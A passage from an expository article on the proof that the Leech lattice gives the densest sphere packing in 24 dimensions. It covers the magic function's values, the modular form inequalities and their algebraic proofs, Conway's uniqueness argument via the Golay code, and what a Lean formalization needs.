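The omitted terms shrink exponentially and produce no poles. Divided by π² and integrated against $e^{-\pi r^2t}$, the term in t alone gives $113218560/(\pi^3r^4)$. Near r = 0 the sine factor is approximately $\pi^2r^4/4$, small enough to wipe out every other term in the limit, so

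$$a(0)=4i\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{4}\cdot\frac{113218560}{\pi^3}=\frac{113218560\,i}{\pi}.$$

At r = √2 the surviving term is $t\,e^{2\pi t}$. It contributes $725760/(\pi^3(r^2-2)^2)$, while the sine factor is approximately $\pi^2(r^2-2)^2/4$. The same cancellation gives

$$a(\sqrt2)=\frac{725760\,i}{\pi}.$$

In ψ_I(it) the growing terms are pure exponentials, without a factor t. They give simple poles, too weak to remove a double root, so b(0) = b(√2) = 0. Only a contributes to f at these two points:

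$$f(0)=-\frac{\pi i}{113218560}\cdot\frac{113218560\,i}{\pi}=1,\qquad f(\sqrt2)=\frac{725760}{113218560}=\frac1{156}.$$

The last fraction is exact, since 156 × 725,760 = 113,218,560. $\widehat f$ has the same values as $f$ at 0 and √2, because b is zero at both points.

The condition f(0) = 1 determines the coefficient of a, and the root at r = 2 determines the coefficient of b. Both eigenfunctions have single roots at r = 2, with slopes a′(2) = −3456i/π and b′(2) = −8πi. In f, a and b each contribute −1/32760 to the slope, so f′(2) = −1/16380. In $\widehat f$, their contributions have opposite signs and cancel. So f changes sign at r = 2 but $\widehat f$ does not, as the Cohn–Elkies bound requires.

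One can check this slope without any modular forms. Write Poisson's formula for the Leech lattice stretched by a factor s, differentiate with respect to s, and set s = 1. On the side of f only the 196,560 shortest vectors contribute, because all the longer ones sit at double roots. On the other side only the origin contributes, and what remains is

$$196560\cdot 2\cdot f'(2)=-24,$$

so f′(2) = −24/393120 = −1/16380 again.

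The formula for f also explains the rational numbers that Cohn and Miller had found. The coefficients of r² in a and b depend only on the growing terms, whose coefficients are whole numbers apart from powers of π, and these powers cancel in f. The r² coefficients of f and its Fourier transform are therefore −14347/5460 and −205/156, as conjectured. Higher Taylor coefficients also depend on the remaining integrals and do not appear to be rational.

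### The 8- and 24-dimensional constructions compared

The two constructions follow the same pattern. In d dimensions the transform of a Gaussian carries the factor $z^{-d/2}$ (for d divisible by 8), and the change of variable in dz contributes two more powers of z, so the right weight for ψ_I is 2 − d/2. The weight of φ is 4 − d/2, which is higher by 2 because Φ has to contain the term z²φ(z).

| | E8 lattice (d = 8) | Leech lattice (d = 24) |
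|---|---|---|
| Weight of φ, 4 − d/2 | 0 | −8 |
| Weight of ψ_I, 2 − d/2 | −2 | −10 |
| Denominator of φ and ψ_I | Δ | Δ² |
| Fastest growth on the imaginary axis | $e^{2\pi t}$ | $e^{4\pi t}$ |
| Defining integrals converge for | r > √2 | r > 2 |
| f at √2 | single root | 1/156 |
| f at 2 | double root | single root |
| $\widehat f$ at √2 | double root | 1/156 |
| $\widehat f$ at 2 | double root | double root |

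For E8 the forms are short. With the same letters,

$$\varphi=\frac{(E_2E_4-E_6)^2}{\Delta},\qquad \psi_I=\frac{\Theta_{01}^{12}\,\bigl(5\Theta_{10}^8+5\Theta_{01}^4\Theta_{10}^4+2\Theta_{01}^8\bigr)}{2\Delta}.$$

Viazovska writes both as sums of simpler fractions, but they are the same functions.

The extra power of Δ in 24 dimensions comes from the gap in the Leech lattice's vector lengths. Dividing by Δ allows growth like $q^{-1}$, or $e^{2\pi t}$, which produces poles no further out than r = √2. This is enough for E8, where only the root at 0 must be removed entirely and the root at √2 must become single in f. The Leech function must also have no root at √2, and its single root is at 2. This takes a double pole at √2 and a simple pole at 2, which require growth like $e^{4\pi t}$ and therefore a denominator of Δ².

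Poisson summation also shows why the Leech function cannot be negative at √2. Besides the Leech lattice there are 23 other even unimodular lattices in 24 dimensions. Take one of them, with N vectors of length √2. Since f and $\widehat f$ vanish at √4, √6 and every later length, Poisson's formula for that lattice reduces to

$$1+N f(\sqrt2)=1+N\widehat f(\sqrt2).$$

So f and $\widehat f$ have the same value at √2, and $\widehat f$ must never be negative. The explicit formula gives their shared value at √2 as 1/156. The additional pole at √2 also complicates the proof that $\widehat f$ is nonnegative, the last condition f must meet.

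## The inequalities behind the 24-dimensional proof

Two of the Cohn–Elkies conditions still need proof: f must not be positive at any distance r ≥ 2, and $\widehat f$ must not be negative anywhere. Cohn and colleagues reduced both to three inequalities in one positive variable t (Lemmas A.1 to A.3 in the appendix to their paper), which they proved with a computer. Seewoo Lee later found a proof that needs almost no computation, which matters for a formal version.

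### From f to φ and ψ_S

For r > 2, put z = it in the integrals that define a and b, and combine them as in the formula for f. The result is

$$f(r)=\sin^2(\pi r^2/2)\int_0^\infty A(t)\,e^{-\pi r^2t}\,dt,\qquad \widehat f(r)=\sin^2(\pi r^2/2)\int_0^\infty B(t)\,e^{-\pi r^2t}\,dt,$$

where

$$A(t)=\frac{\pi\,t^{10}}{28304640}\Bigl(\varphi(i/t)+\frac{432}{\pi^2}\psi_S(i/t)\Bigr)$$

and B(t) is the same expression with a minus sign before 432/π². Neither the squared sine nor the exponential is ever negative. So f(r) ≤ 0 for r > 2 if A is never positive, and $\widehat f(r)\ge0$ for r > 2 if B is never negative. As t runs through the positive numbers so does 1/t, and it is enough to show that, for every t > 0,

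$$\varphi(it)+\frac{432}{\pi^2}\psi_S(it)\le 0,\qquad \varphi(it)-\frac{432}{\pi^2}\psi_S(it)\ge 0 .$$

The inequality with the plus sign is the easier one. From the definition of ψ_S,

$$\psi_S=-\frac{\Theta_{10}^{20}\bigl(7\Theta_{01}^8+7\Theta_{01}^4\Theta_{10}^4+2\Theta_{10}^8\bigr)}{\Delta^2},$$

and on the imaginary axis the theta functions and Δ are all positive, so ψ_S(it) is negative. Lemma A.1 states that φ(it) is negative too.

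Because of the minus sign, the two terms have opposite signs. Lemma A.2 states that the difference is strictly positive, or equivalently that the ratio φ(it)/ψ_S(it) is always below 432/π², about 43.77. For large t the ratio is far below this bound, because φ(it) shrinks like $e^{-2\pi t}$ and ψ_S(it) only like $e^{-\pi t}$. At t = 1 the ratio is about 20.1. As t tends to 0 it rises towards 432/π², so no smaller constant would work as the bound.

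### The range below √2

The integral for $\widehat f$ converges somewhat further in than r = 2. The functions φ and ψ_S each contribute a term in $e^{4\pi t}$, and in B these terms cancel. What remains is

$$B(t)=\frac{e^{2\pi t}}{39}\Bigl(t-\frac{10}{3\pi}\Bigr)+O(t),$$

where O(t) stands for terms that grow no faster than a multiple of t. The factor $e^{-\pi r^2t}$ can overcome this growth only if r > √2. Lemma A.2 therefore proves that $\widehat f$ is nonnegative beyond √2 but not below it. No rearrangement could make the integral converge at √2, since the sine factor would then force $\widehat f(\sqrt2)$ to be 0 and its value is 1/156.

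This difficulty does not arise in 8 dimensions, where the two contributions grow only like $e^{2\pi t}$ and the cancellation removes that growth entirely. The expansions in Romik's *On Viazovska's modular form inequalities* (2023) show this. With denominators cleared, both series have constant term 2, and after subtraction the function that corresponds to B grows only linearly. Its integral converges for every r > 0, so two inequalities finish the proof.

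Below √2, the value of the 24-dimensional $\widehat f$ comes from analytic continuation, the extension of a formula beyond the range where its integral converges. A continued integral need not have the same sign as its integrand, so knowing that B is positive is not enough to determine the sign of $\widehat f$ there. For example, the integral of $e^{2\pi t}e^{-\pi r^2t}$ equals $1/(\pi(r^2-2))$ for r > √2, and at r = 1 this formula gives −1/π, although the integrand is positive throughout.

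Cohn and colleagues get round this by separating off the growing terms. Write g(t) for the part of B(t) that stands before O(t) above, and subtract g from B for t ≥ 1 only. Put s = 2 − r². For r > √2 the subtracted part integrates to

$$E(r)=\int_1^\infty g(t)\,e^{-\pi r^2t}\,dt=\frac{e^{\pi s}}{117\pi^2s^2}\Bigl(3+(10-3\pi)\,s\Bigr),$$

and so

$$\frac{\widehat f(r)}{\sin^2(\pi r^2/2)}=E(r)+\int_0^1B(t)\,e^{-\pi r^2t}\,dt+\int_1^\infty\bigl(B(t)-g(t)\bigr)e^{-\pi r^2t}\,dt .$$

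Both integrals on the right now converge for every r > 0. By analytic continuation, the identity also holds for r between 0 and √2 if E(r) denotes the closed formula and not the integral it came from.

It remains to check the signs for 0 < r < √2.

- E(r) is positive, because s > 0 and π < 10/3, which makes both terms in the bracket positive.
- The integral from 0 to 1 is nonnegative by Lemma A.2.
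- The integral from 1 onwards is nonnegative if B(t) > g(t) for all t ≥ 1, which is Lemma A.3.

At r = 1, for instance,

$$E(1)=\frac{13-3\pi}{117\pi^2}\,e^{\pi}\approx 0.0716 .$$

The integral of $g(t)e^{-\pi t}$ diverges because its integrand grows like $t\,e^{\pi t}$, so the value 0.0716 comes from the continued formula. Since sin²(π/2) = 1, 0.0716 is also a lower bound for $\widehat f(1)$. At the two remaining points, 0 and √2, the known values of $\widehat f$ are positive.

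### Fifty terms and Sturm's theorem

Viazovska had checked the inequalities in her 8-dimensional proof with interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with ranges certain to contain the true numbers. Cohn and colleagues used a different method, which ends in exact arithmetic with fractions, for inequalities such as Lemma A.1 when t ≥ 1.

1. Multiply φ by Δ², which is positive on the imaginary axis. The product is a polynomial in $E_2$, $E_4$ and $E_6$, so the coefficients of its q-series grow slowly. Simple estimates show that the coefficient of $q^n$ is at most 513,200,655,360 (n+1)²⁰ in absolute value.
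2. Cut the series off before $q^{50}$. Since $q=e^{-2\pi t}$ is less than 1/535, the bound on the coefficients implies that all the discarded terms together come to at most $10^{-50}q^6$.
3. Add $10^{-50}q^6$ to the truncated series, to allow for the worst case. What is left is a polynomial in q with rational coefficients.
4. Show that this polynomial does not change sign for q between 0 and 1/535. Near q = 0 it is negative, because its first term is $-3657830400\,q^3$, so it is negative on the whole interval.

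The last step uses Sturm's theorem, which counts the real roots of a polynomial without finding them. The method builds a list of polynomials that starts with p and its derivative. Each later entry is the remainder from dividing the entry two places before it by the entry just before it, with the sign reversed. The list ends when a division leaves no remainder. If a < b and neither is a root of p, the number of distinct roots between them is the number of sign changes along the list at a minus the number at b, ignoring zeros. For p = x² − 2, the list is x² − 2, 2x, 2. The signs are −, 0, + at x = 0, which is one change, and +, +, + at x = 2, which is none, so p has exactly one root between 0 and 2.

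For t ≤ 1 the series converges too slowly, so Cohn and colleagues first replace t by 1/t. The transformation rules then introduce factors of t and π, which must be removed to get a polynomial in √q with rational coefficients. Cohn and colleagues replace π by a fraction just above or below it, accurate to ten decimal places, and use the bounds $1\le t\le 1/(23\sqrt q)$ to remove t. Sturm's theorem then applies to the resulting polynomial on the interval from 0 to 1/23.

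Lemma A.2 needs the same two cases, and Lemma A.3 needs only t ≥ 1, so the proof reduces to five polynomials. The error bound of $10^{-50}q^6$ is small enough for all five. Cohn and colleagues published their code, written for the free algebra system PARI/GP, and say that the calculations could be repeated in any other computer algebra system. They did not try to optimise the estimates. Because the inequalities are strict and their limiting behaviour is easy to analyse, a finite calculation was certain to settle them.

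### What Lean would need

A referee can run the PARI/GP file and be reasonably satisfied, but a Lean formalization requires a proof that Lean's kernel can check. When PARI/GP reports that a polynomial has no roots in an interval, it doesn't produce a proof in Lean's logic. Someone could add the answer as an axiom, but the final theorem would then depend on that assumption.

The calculation could be repeated inside Lean, but that would require formal proofs of Sturm's theorem (or another test for positivity), the bounds on the coefficients and the estimate for the discarded terms. The kernel would also have to check the exact arithmetic for all five polynomials, some of which have powers of √q up to the 99th. This would be a lot of work for a step that contains little of the proof's mathematical interest.

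The Lean command `native_decide` is a shortcut that compiles a calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use it in their work on dimension 4 for three counts that depend on a long search. As they point out, anyone who relies on such a result has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and Lean's list of the axioms behind each theorem records this. The compiler is a much larger program than the kernel, so a proof that uses the shortcut loses part of what makes formal proofs attractive.

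### Lee's algebraic proof

In 2023, Romik found a proof of the 8-dimensional inequalities that avoids the problem by using less arithmetic. It treats t ≥ 1 and t ≤ 1 separately and compares functions with their known values at z = i, such as $E_2(i)=3/\pi$. In one part of the argument, after both functions are multiplied by $e^{3\pi t}$, the one that should be smaller is at most about 13,130 and the other is at least 20,480. A person can check every step by hand. Romik's paper does not treat the 24-dimensional inequalities.

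Lee's *Algebraic proof of modular form inequalities for optimal sphere packings* (2024) proves both inequalities in 8 dimensions and all three in 24. The Sphere Packing Project, the team behind the 8-dimensional formalization, adopted this proof instead of Viazovska's because it looked easier to formalize.

In 24 dimensions Lee works with F = −Δ²φ and G = −Δ²ψ_S, which have no denominators. Lemma A.1 becomes F(it) > 0, and Lemma A.2 becomes F(it)/G(it) < 432/π². The main tool is the Serre derivative,

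$$\partial_kF=F'-\frac{k}{12}E_2F,\qquad F'=\frac{1}{2\pi i}\frac{dF}{dz}.$$

Since Δ′ = E₂Δ, a short calculation gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{F(it)}{\Delta(it)^{k/12}}\right)=-2\pi\,\frac{(\partial_kF)(it)}{\Delta(it)^{k/12}} .$$

If $\partial_kF$ is positive on the imaginary axis, the quotient on the left decreases as t grows. If F(it) is also positive for all large t, then the quotient and F(it) are positive for every t > 0. Proving that F(it) is always positive therefore only requires checking the sign of $\partial_kF$ on the imaginary axis and the first term of the q-series of F.

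For Lemma A.1, Lee shows that

$$\partial_{14}F=6706022400\,X_{6,1}X_{12,1}.$$

Here $X_{w,s}$ is the extremal quasimodular form of weight w and depth s, the one whose q-series starts as late as possible, scaled so that its first coefficient is 1. For example, $X_{6,1}=(E_2E_4-E_6)/720=q+18q^2+84q^3+\cdots$. All the coefficients of $X_{6,1}$ and $X_{12,1}$ are nonnegative, so the product is positive on the imaginary axis. The series for F begins with $3657830400\,q^3$, which settles its sign for large t, and Lemma A.1 follows. (On the way Lee proves a conjecture of Kaneko and Koike, that every extremal form of depth 1 has nonnegative coefficients.)

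The proof of Lemma A.2 explains where the odd constant 432/π² comes from. The transformation rules for F and G give

$$\lim_{t\to0^+}\frac{F(it)}{G(it)}=\frac{36}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{49-25}{2}=\frac{432}{\pi^2},$$

so it is enough to show that F/G decreases as t grows. This amounts to the positivity of L = F′G − FG′. Lee finds the identities

$$\partial_{14}^2F=\frac{14}{9}E_4F+c\,\Delta X_{8,2},\qquad \partial_{14}^2G=\frac{14}{9}E_4G,$$

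with c a positive whole number and $\partial_{14}^2$ the Serre derivative applied twice, with k = 14 and then k = 16. By the product rule,

$$\partial_{30}L=(\partial_{14}^2F)\,G-F\,(\partial_{14}^2G)=c\,\Delta X_{8,2}\,G .$$

The $E_4$ terms cancel, and everything left is positive. For large t, F′/F is close to 3 and G′/G is close to 5/2, because the series for F and G begin with $q^3$ and $q^{5/2}$. So L is positive for large t, and therefore everywhere.

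Lemma A.3 takes more effort because it mixes modular forms with a power of t and an exponential. Between t = 1 and t = 10/(3π), about 1.06, g(t) is not positive and Lemma A.2 is enough. For larger t, Lee uses $\Delta(it)<e^{-2\pi t}$ to replace the exponential by 1/Δ, then substitutes 1/t for t and divides by G. The difference between the two sides of the new inequality tends to 0 as t → 0, and Lee proves that it increases with t up to 3π/10, so the inequality holds on the whole remaining range. The argument again uses π < 10/3, which Lee proves by comparing a circle of radius 1 with a regular octagon drawn around it.

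The same method is easier in 8 dimensions. The function corresponding to F is the square $(E_2E_4-E_6)^2$, so its sign is obvious. The competing inequality follows from a decreasing quotient whose limit is 18/π², and the proof needs no counterpart of Lemma A.3.

Lee uses SageMath, a computer algebra system, only to confirm identities like those above. Every quasimodular form involved is a polynomial in a few generators, so checking an identity means expanding two polynomials and comparing them. An appendix also checks the identities by hand. Lean can make such comparisons automatically and give the kernel a complete proof. The rest of the argument consists of derivatives, limits and signs of coefficients, with no cut-off series or error bounds.

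*Inequalities involving polynomials and quasimodular forms* (Lee, February 2026) gives a second algebraic proof of Lemma A.2. The proof factors L directly and writes the only factor of uncertain sign as a sum of six positive products. AxiomProver, an AI system from Axiom Math, supplied Lean proofs for a few auxiliary inequalities elsewhere in the paper.

### The route Gauss took

No published account establishes how Gauss proved the three lemmas in 24 dimensions. Math, Inc. says Gauss's only input was the original paper, whose appendix contains the argument using Sturm's theorem, and the company's Auguste Poiroux told Scientific American the same. But Gauss also searched the literature when it needed to, and Lee's 2024 proof had been public for more than a year and a half. Lee's argument seems the likelier choice because it suits Lean much better, but this is a guess. Even for the 8-dimensional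 code, where the blueprint prescribed Lee's proof, Hariharan and colleagues were still investigating how closely Gauss had followed the plan.

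## The uniqueness of the Leech lattice

The three inequalities complete the list of conditions on f, so no packing in 24 dimensions has a density above π¹²/12!. The Leech lattice attains this maximum. The theorem of Cohn and colleagues also includes the claim that it is the only periodic packing that does, apart from scaled, rotated, reflected or translated copies.

The first claim requires very little knowledge of the Leech lattice. Since f supplies the upper limit, a single example that reaches it is enough, and any lattice with one point per unit volume and shortest nonzero vectors of length 2 will do. It doesn't matter whether the lattice is even, or its own dual, or the only one of its kind. The second claim is more demanding. An unknown optimal packing comes without coordinates, and one has to show that the few properties it must have belong to the Leech lattice alone. (When Math, Inc.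 announced the formal proof, it claimed optimality and did not mention uniqueness.)

### The binary Golay code

The usual construction of the Leech lattice starts from the extended binary Golay code, an error-correcting code made up of 2¹² = 4,096 strings of 24 zeros and ones, called codewords. Adding two codewords position by position, with the rule 1 + 1 = 0, always gives another codeword. The weight of a codeword is the number of ones in it. Every codeword's weight is a multiple of 4, and none has weight 4.

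*The Niemeier lattices* (2019), lecture notes from Harvard, gives twelve codewords that generate the rest. The positions form a left half and a right half, each numbered from 0 to 11. One generator is all ones. For each i from 1 to 11, there is another generator with eight ones. One of these is at i on the left. The other seven are on the right, at 0, at i, and at the five places j from 1 to 11 for which i − j is a nonzero square modulo 11, that is, 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9. For i = 1, the ones on the right are at 0, 1, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 11.

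Any two generators overlap in an even number of positions, which keeps all the weights multiples of 4. A search through the 4,096 sums confirms that none has weight 4. Adding the string of 24 ones turns weight w into 24 − w, so weight 20 cannot occur either. The possible weights are 0, 8, 12, 16 and 24.

Counting the lattice's shortest vectors requires the number of codewords of weight 8, called octads. Two octads share at most four positions, since otherwise their sum would have a weight between 0 and 8. Five given positions therefore lie in at most one octad. To see that they always lie in one, sort all 2²⁴ strings into classes, putting two strings together if they differ by a codeword. There are 2²⁴/2¹² = 4,096 classes. Two different strings of weight at most 4 can share a class only if both have weight 4 and they have no position in common, so no class contains more than six of them.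 The strings of weight 0 to 4 therefore occupy at least

$$1+24+276+2024+\frac{10626}{6}=4096$$

classes. That is all of them, so each class with strings of weight 4 contains exactly six, and these divide the 24 positions into six sets of four. Given five positions, take the division in which the first four form one of the sets. That set and the set containing the fifth position together make an octad. There are 42,504 ways to choose five positions and each octad accounts for 56 of them, which gives 42,504/56 = 759 octads.

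### Coordinates and shortest vectors

The Leech lattice consists of the vectors $(a_1,\dots,a_{24})/\sqrt8$ whose coordinates $a_i$ are whole numbers of one of two kinds:

- all $a_i$ are even, the positions where $a_i$ leaves remainder 2 on division by 4 form a codeword, and the sum of the $a_i$ is a multiple of 8;
- all $a_i$ are odd, the positions where $a_i$ leaves remainder 3 on division by 4 form a codeword, and the sum of the $a_i$ leaves remainder 4 on division by 8.

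The set is closed under addition and subtraction. The sum of two odd vectors obeys the first rule because the string of 24 ones is a codeword. Among all whole-number vectors, a fraction $2^{-24}$ have only even coordinates. Of those, a fraction $2^{-12}$ follow a codeword, and half of these have the right sum. There are equally many odd vectors, so the set before scaling contains a fraction $2^{-36}$ of all whole-number vectors. Dividing by √8 in each of 24 directions multiplies the number of points per unit volume by $8^{12}=2^{36}$, so the lattice has exactly one point per unit volume.

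The squared length of a vector is $(a_1^2+\dots+a_{24}^2)/8$, so a minimum length of 2 means that the sum of squares is at least 32 for every nonzero vector.

1. Suppose the coordinates are even and the codeword is not zero. At least eight coordinates are then ±2 or larger in size, and their squares add up to at least 8 × 4 = 32.
2. Suppose the codeword is zero, so that every coordinate is a multiple of 4. A single ±4 would violate the condition on the sum. There must be two nonzero coordinates, with squares adding up to at least 32, or one of size at least 8.
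3. Suppose the coordinates are odd. If all were ±1, the minus signs would mark a codeword of some weight w, and the sum would be 24 − 2w. Since w is a multiple of 4, this is a multiple of 8, which the rule for odd vectors forbids. So some coordinate has size at least 3, and the sum of squares is at least 9 + 23 = 32.

The same three cases give all the vectors of length exactly 2.

| Coordinates $a_i$ | Choices | Number |
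|---|---|---|
| two of ±4, the rest 0 | 276 pairs of positions × 4 choices of sign | 1,104 |
| eight of ±2 on an octad, the rest 0 | 759 octads × 2⁷ choices of sign | 97,152 |
| one of ±3, the rest ±1 | 24 positions × 4,096 codewords | 98,304 |
| **Total** | | **196,560** |

In the second row, the number of minus signs must be even, which halves the 2⁸ choices. In the third row, the codeword and the position of the 3 determine every sign.

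This is enough for the first half of the theorem. The second half also uses the evenness of every squared length, which follows from a similar calculation with remainders. Because $2\langle x,y\rangle=|x+y|^2-|x|^2-|y|^2$, the inner products are then whole numbers, and the lattice is even and unimodular.

### From an optimal packing to a lattice

The argument for uniqueness is older than the magic function. In *New upper bounds on sphere packings I* (2003), Cohn and Elkies showed that uniqueness among periodic packings would follow from a suitable auxiliary function with no roots beyond r = 2 except at the vector lengths of the Leech lattice. They did not need to restrict the roots of its transform in this way.

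The 2016 function f has this property. For r > 2, it equals a squared sine times an integral that contains the function A. Since A is continuous, never positive and not identically zero, the integral is strictly negative. The only roots of f for r ≥ 2 are therefore 2 and the points where the sine vanishes, √6, √8 and so on.

Any periodic packing of the greatest density can be scaled so that its balls have radius 1 and shifted so that one of the centres is at the origin. Its density equals the volume of one ball, so it has one centre per unit volume.

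1. Since the packing attains the Cohn–Elkies bound, f vanishes at the difference between any two distinct centres. Every squared distance between centres is therefore an even whole number, at least 4.
2. For any centres x and y, the origin is a centre too, so |x|², |y|² and |x − y|² are all even. It follows that

$$\langle x,y\rangle=\frac{|x|^2+|y|^2-|x-y|^2}{2}$$

is a whole number.

3. Let L be the set of all sums and differences of centres, with repetition allowed. Inner products in L are again whole numbers, and squared lengths are even. No two points of L are closer than √2, so L is a lattice.
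4. The square of the volume of L's cell is the determinant of a matrix of inner products. This is a positive whole number, so the volume is at least 1 and L has at most one point per unit volume. But L contains all the centres, which already number one per unit volume. L therefore has a cell of volume 1 and no points besides the centres, because by periodicity even one missing point would recur and lower the density.

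The packing is therefore a lattice packing, and its lattice L is even and unimodular. The last step also excludes vectors of length √2, which L might have contained until then, because every point of L is now known to be the centre of a ball of radius 1, and the centres of non-overlapping balls of that radius are at least 2 apart.

This works only for special packings. Cohn and Elkies point out that in three dimensions, infinitely many periodic packings share the greatest density, because layers of spheres can be stacked in many different orders.

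In 8 dimensions the argument is nearly complete at this point, since E8 is the only even unimodular lattice. In 24 dimensions there are 23 others besides the Leech lattice, but they all contain vectors of length √2. These vectors limit the balls to radius √2/2, so the resulting packings are only 1/4,096 as dense as the Leech packing. The remaining step is to show that a 24-dimensional even unimodular lattice without vectors of length √2 must be the Leech lattice.

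### Conway's characterization

Conway (1969), in *A characterisation of Leech's lattice*, gave a short proof, which *The Niemeier lattices* describes. It begins with the theta series, the modular form of weight 12 whose coefficients count the lattice vectors of each length. Every modular form of weight 12 is a combination of $E_4^3$ and Δ. To expand $E_4^3$ one can use a formula that Moorhouse (1991) derives in *The E8 Root Lattice and Conway's Ovoids*: the coefficient of $q^n$ in $E_4$ is 240 times the sum of the cubes of the divisors of n. This gives

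$$\begin{aligned}E_4^3&=1+720q+179280q^2+16954560q^3+\cdots\\720\,\Delta&=720q-17280q^2+181440q^3-\cdots\end{aligned}$$

The theta series of L must begin with 1, for the origin, and have no q term, because L has no vectors of length √2. Only one combination satisfies both conditions:

$$E_4^3-720\,\Delta=1+196560q^2+16773120q^3+398034000q^4+\cdots$$

So any such lattice has exactly 196,560 vectors of squared length 4, 16,773,120 of squared length 6, and 398,034,000 of squared length 8. The first number matches the count obtained from the Golay code.

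Next, Conway counted classes, much as in the proof that there are 759 octads. Put two vectors of L in the same class if their difference is twice a vector of L. In terms of a basis, a vector's class depends only on whether each of its 24 coefficients is even or odd, so there are 2²⁴ classes. Suppose x and y are in the same class and y is neither x nor −x. Then x + y and x − y are each twice a nonzero vector of L, so each has squared length at least 16, and

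$$|x|^2+|y|^2=\frac{|x+y|^2+|x-y|^2}{2}\ge 16 .$$

If neither |x|² nor |y|² exceeds 8, both must equal 8, and x + y and x − y must have the same length, which makes x and y perpendicular. A vector of squared length 4 or 6 thus shares its class with no vector of squared length up to 8 except its own negative. Vectors of squared length 8 can share a class only if they are opposite or perpendicular, and since 24-dimensional space has room for only 24 perpendicular directions, there are at most 48 in a class. The short vectors therefore occupy at least

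$$1+\frac{196560}{2}+\frac{16773120}{2}+\frac{398034000}{48}=1+98280+8386560+8292375=16777216$$

classes. This number is exactly 2²⁴. There is no slack anywhere, and so every class that contains a vector of squared length 8 contains a full set of 48, made up of 24 perpendicular vectors and their negatives. Such a set is called a frame.

A frame supplies the coordinates that the unknown lattice lacked, and what remains is a finite problem.

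1. Take the directions of the frame as axes and write the vectors of L as $(a_1,\dots,a_{24})/\sqrt8$. Each frame vector has one coordinate ±8 and 23 zeros. Since all of them are in one class, half the sum of any two that are perpendicular is in L, which gives every vector with two coordinates ±4 and 22 zeros.
2. The inner product of a vector in L with a frame vector is $\pm a_i$, so each $a_i$ is a whole number. The inner products with the vectors of two ±4s are $(\pm a_i\pm a_j)/2$, so the $a_i$ are all even or all odd.
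3. Take a vector with even coordinates and mark the w positions where $a_i/2$ is odd. If there are any, adding vectors of two ±4s reduces it to ±2 at the marked positions and 0 elsewhere. The squared length is now w/2, which must be even and at least 4, so w is a multiple of 4 and at least 8.
4. The marked sets form a code. Its codewords overlap in even numbers of positions, which limits it to 2¹² codewords. The vectors of two ±4s generate a lattice with a cell of volume 2¹³, so L consists of 2¹³ shifted copies of that lattice. Even vectors can account for only 2¹² of these copies. L must therefore contain odd vectors too, and each kind accounts for exactly half.
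5. A code with 2¹² codewords, weights divisible by 4 and none of weight 4 is the Golay code, up to the order of the positions. Now take an odd vector, and reverse axes where necessary until each of its coordinates leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. Adding vectors of two ±4s turns it into either 24 ones or one −3 and 23 ones. Twenty-four ones would have squared length 3, which is odd, so it is the other. Its inner products with the even vectors impose the rule for their sums, and L is the Leech lattice.

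The last step relies on the uniqueness of the Golay code, which needs a proof of its own.

The argument works from any of the 8,292,375 frames, so for any two frames, some symmetry of the lattice carries one to the other. Conway used this to count the symmetries. There are 244,823,040 permutations of positions that preserve the Golay code, and 2¹² times as many symmetries that preserve a given frame. Multiplying by the number of frames gives 8,315,553,613,086,720,000 symmetries in all. Conway's study of the group they form led to three new finite simple groups.

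### Niemeier's list and the densest lattice

Hans-Volker Niemeier had proved uniqueness before Conway by classifying all 24 even unimodular lattices in 24 dimensions in his 1968 Göttingen dissertation, published in 1973. He used neighbours, which are pairs of lattices that share half their points. Starting from one lattice, he found all its neighbours, then all of theirs, and so on until no new lattices appeared. Leech's construction was also a step from one lattice to a neighbour. Dropping the condition on sums from the even vectors above and leaving out the odd ones gives a neighbour of the Leech lattice with 48 vectors of length √2.

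Niemeier's classification relied on a long hand calculation that gave little insight. B. B. Venkov later found a more conceptual way to classify the 23 lattices that have vectors of length √2, but remarked that Conway's treatment of the remaining one, the Leech lattice, was "very pretty and can hardly be improved". The sphere-packing theorem needs only this last case, so a formal proof could leave out the rest of the classification.

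None of this determined which lattice is densest, since other lattices need not be even or unimodular. Blichfeldt had settled dimensions 6 to 8 by 1935, and no other dimension was settled until Cohn and Kumar announced in 2004 that the Leech lattice is the unique densest lattice in 24 dimensions. *Optimality and Uniqueness of the Leech Lattice Among Lattices* gave their full proof in 2009.

They did not have the magic function, so they used the polynomial of degree 803 that came so close to it. With it they proved that in any lattice at least as dense as the Leech lattice, every nonzero vector has a length very close to 2, √6 or √8, or else a length of nearly √10 or more. They then used a second function to show that exactly 196,560 vectors have length close to 2. Further bounds show that the angles between these vectors are very close to those in the Leech lattice, and combinatorial arguments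 match the vectors one by one with the shortest vectors of the Leech lattice. The lattice must therefore be a slight distortion of the Leech lattice. Any small distortion of the Leech lattice into another lattice lowers the density, unless it only rescales or rotates it, so the two must be the same up to scaling and rotation. The computer calculations take less than an hour.

In *The Densest Lattice in Twenty-Four Dimensions*, Cohn and Kumar explained why they did not expect the method to work for all packings. Nobody knew whether the Leech lattice was even locally optimal once the balls could move independently. Every ball in a lattice packing also has the same number of neighbours, but in a general packing their method controls only the average number, and a small minority of balls might have very few. They thought overcoming this second obstacle would take a major advance.

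The exact function avoids both obstacles. Its roots force squared distances to be even whole numbers, not just close to them, so there is no distortion to control. The result for lattices becomes a special case of the 2016 theorem.

Böröczky, Radchenko and Ramos (2023) show in *A Quantitative Stability Result for the Sphere Packing Problem in Dimensions 8 and 24* that a packing almost as dense as the Leech lattice must resemble it locally. If the density of a periodic packing falls short by a sufficiently small fraction ε, most windows of a certain size contain something very close to a piece of the Leech lattice with a few balls missing. The window size grows slowly as ε shrinks. The whole packing need not follow a single pattern, since a nearly optimal packing can consist of large blocks that alternate between two orientations.

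### What mathlib lacked

Proving uniqueness in Lean by Conway's route requires the theta series, the fact that $E_4^3$ and Δ span the modular forms of weight 12, and the uniqueness of the Golay code. Most of the evidence about what mathlib contained at the start of 2026 concerns modular forms. Hariharan and colleagues report that mathlib already had many of the basic facts about Eisenstein series such as $E_4$ when their project began in 2024. They had to construct Δ themselves and prove the dimension formulas for spaces of modular forms, including the one for weight 12. Their proof was non-standard because mathlib did not have enough machinery for contour integrals.

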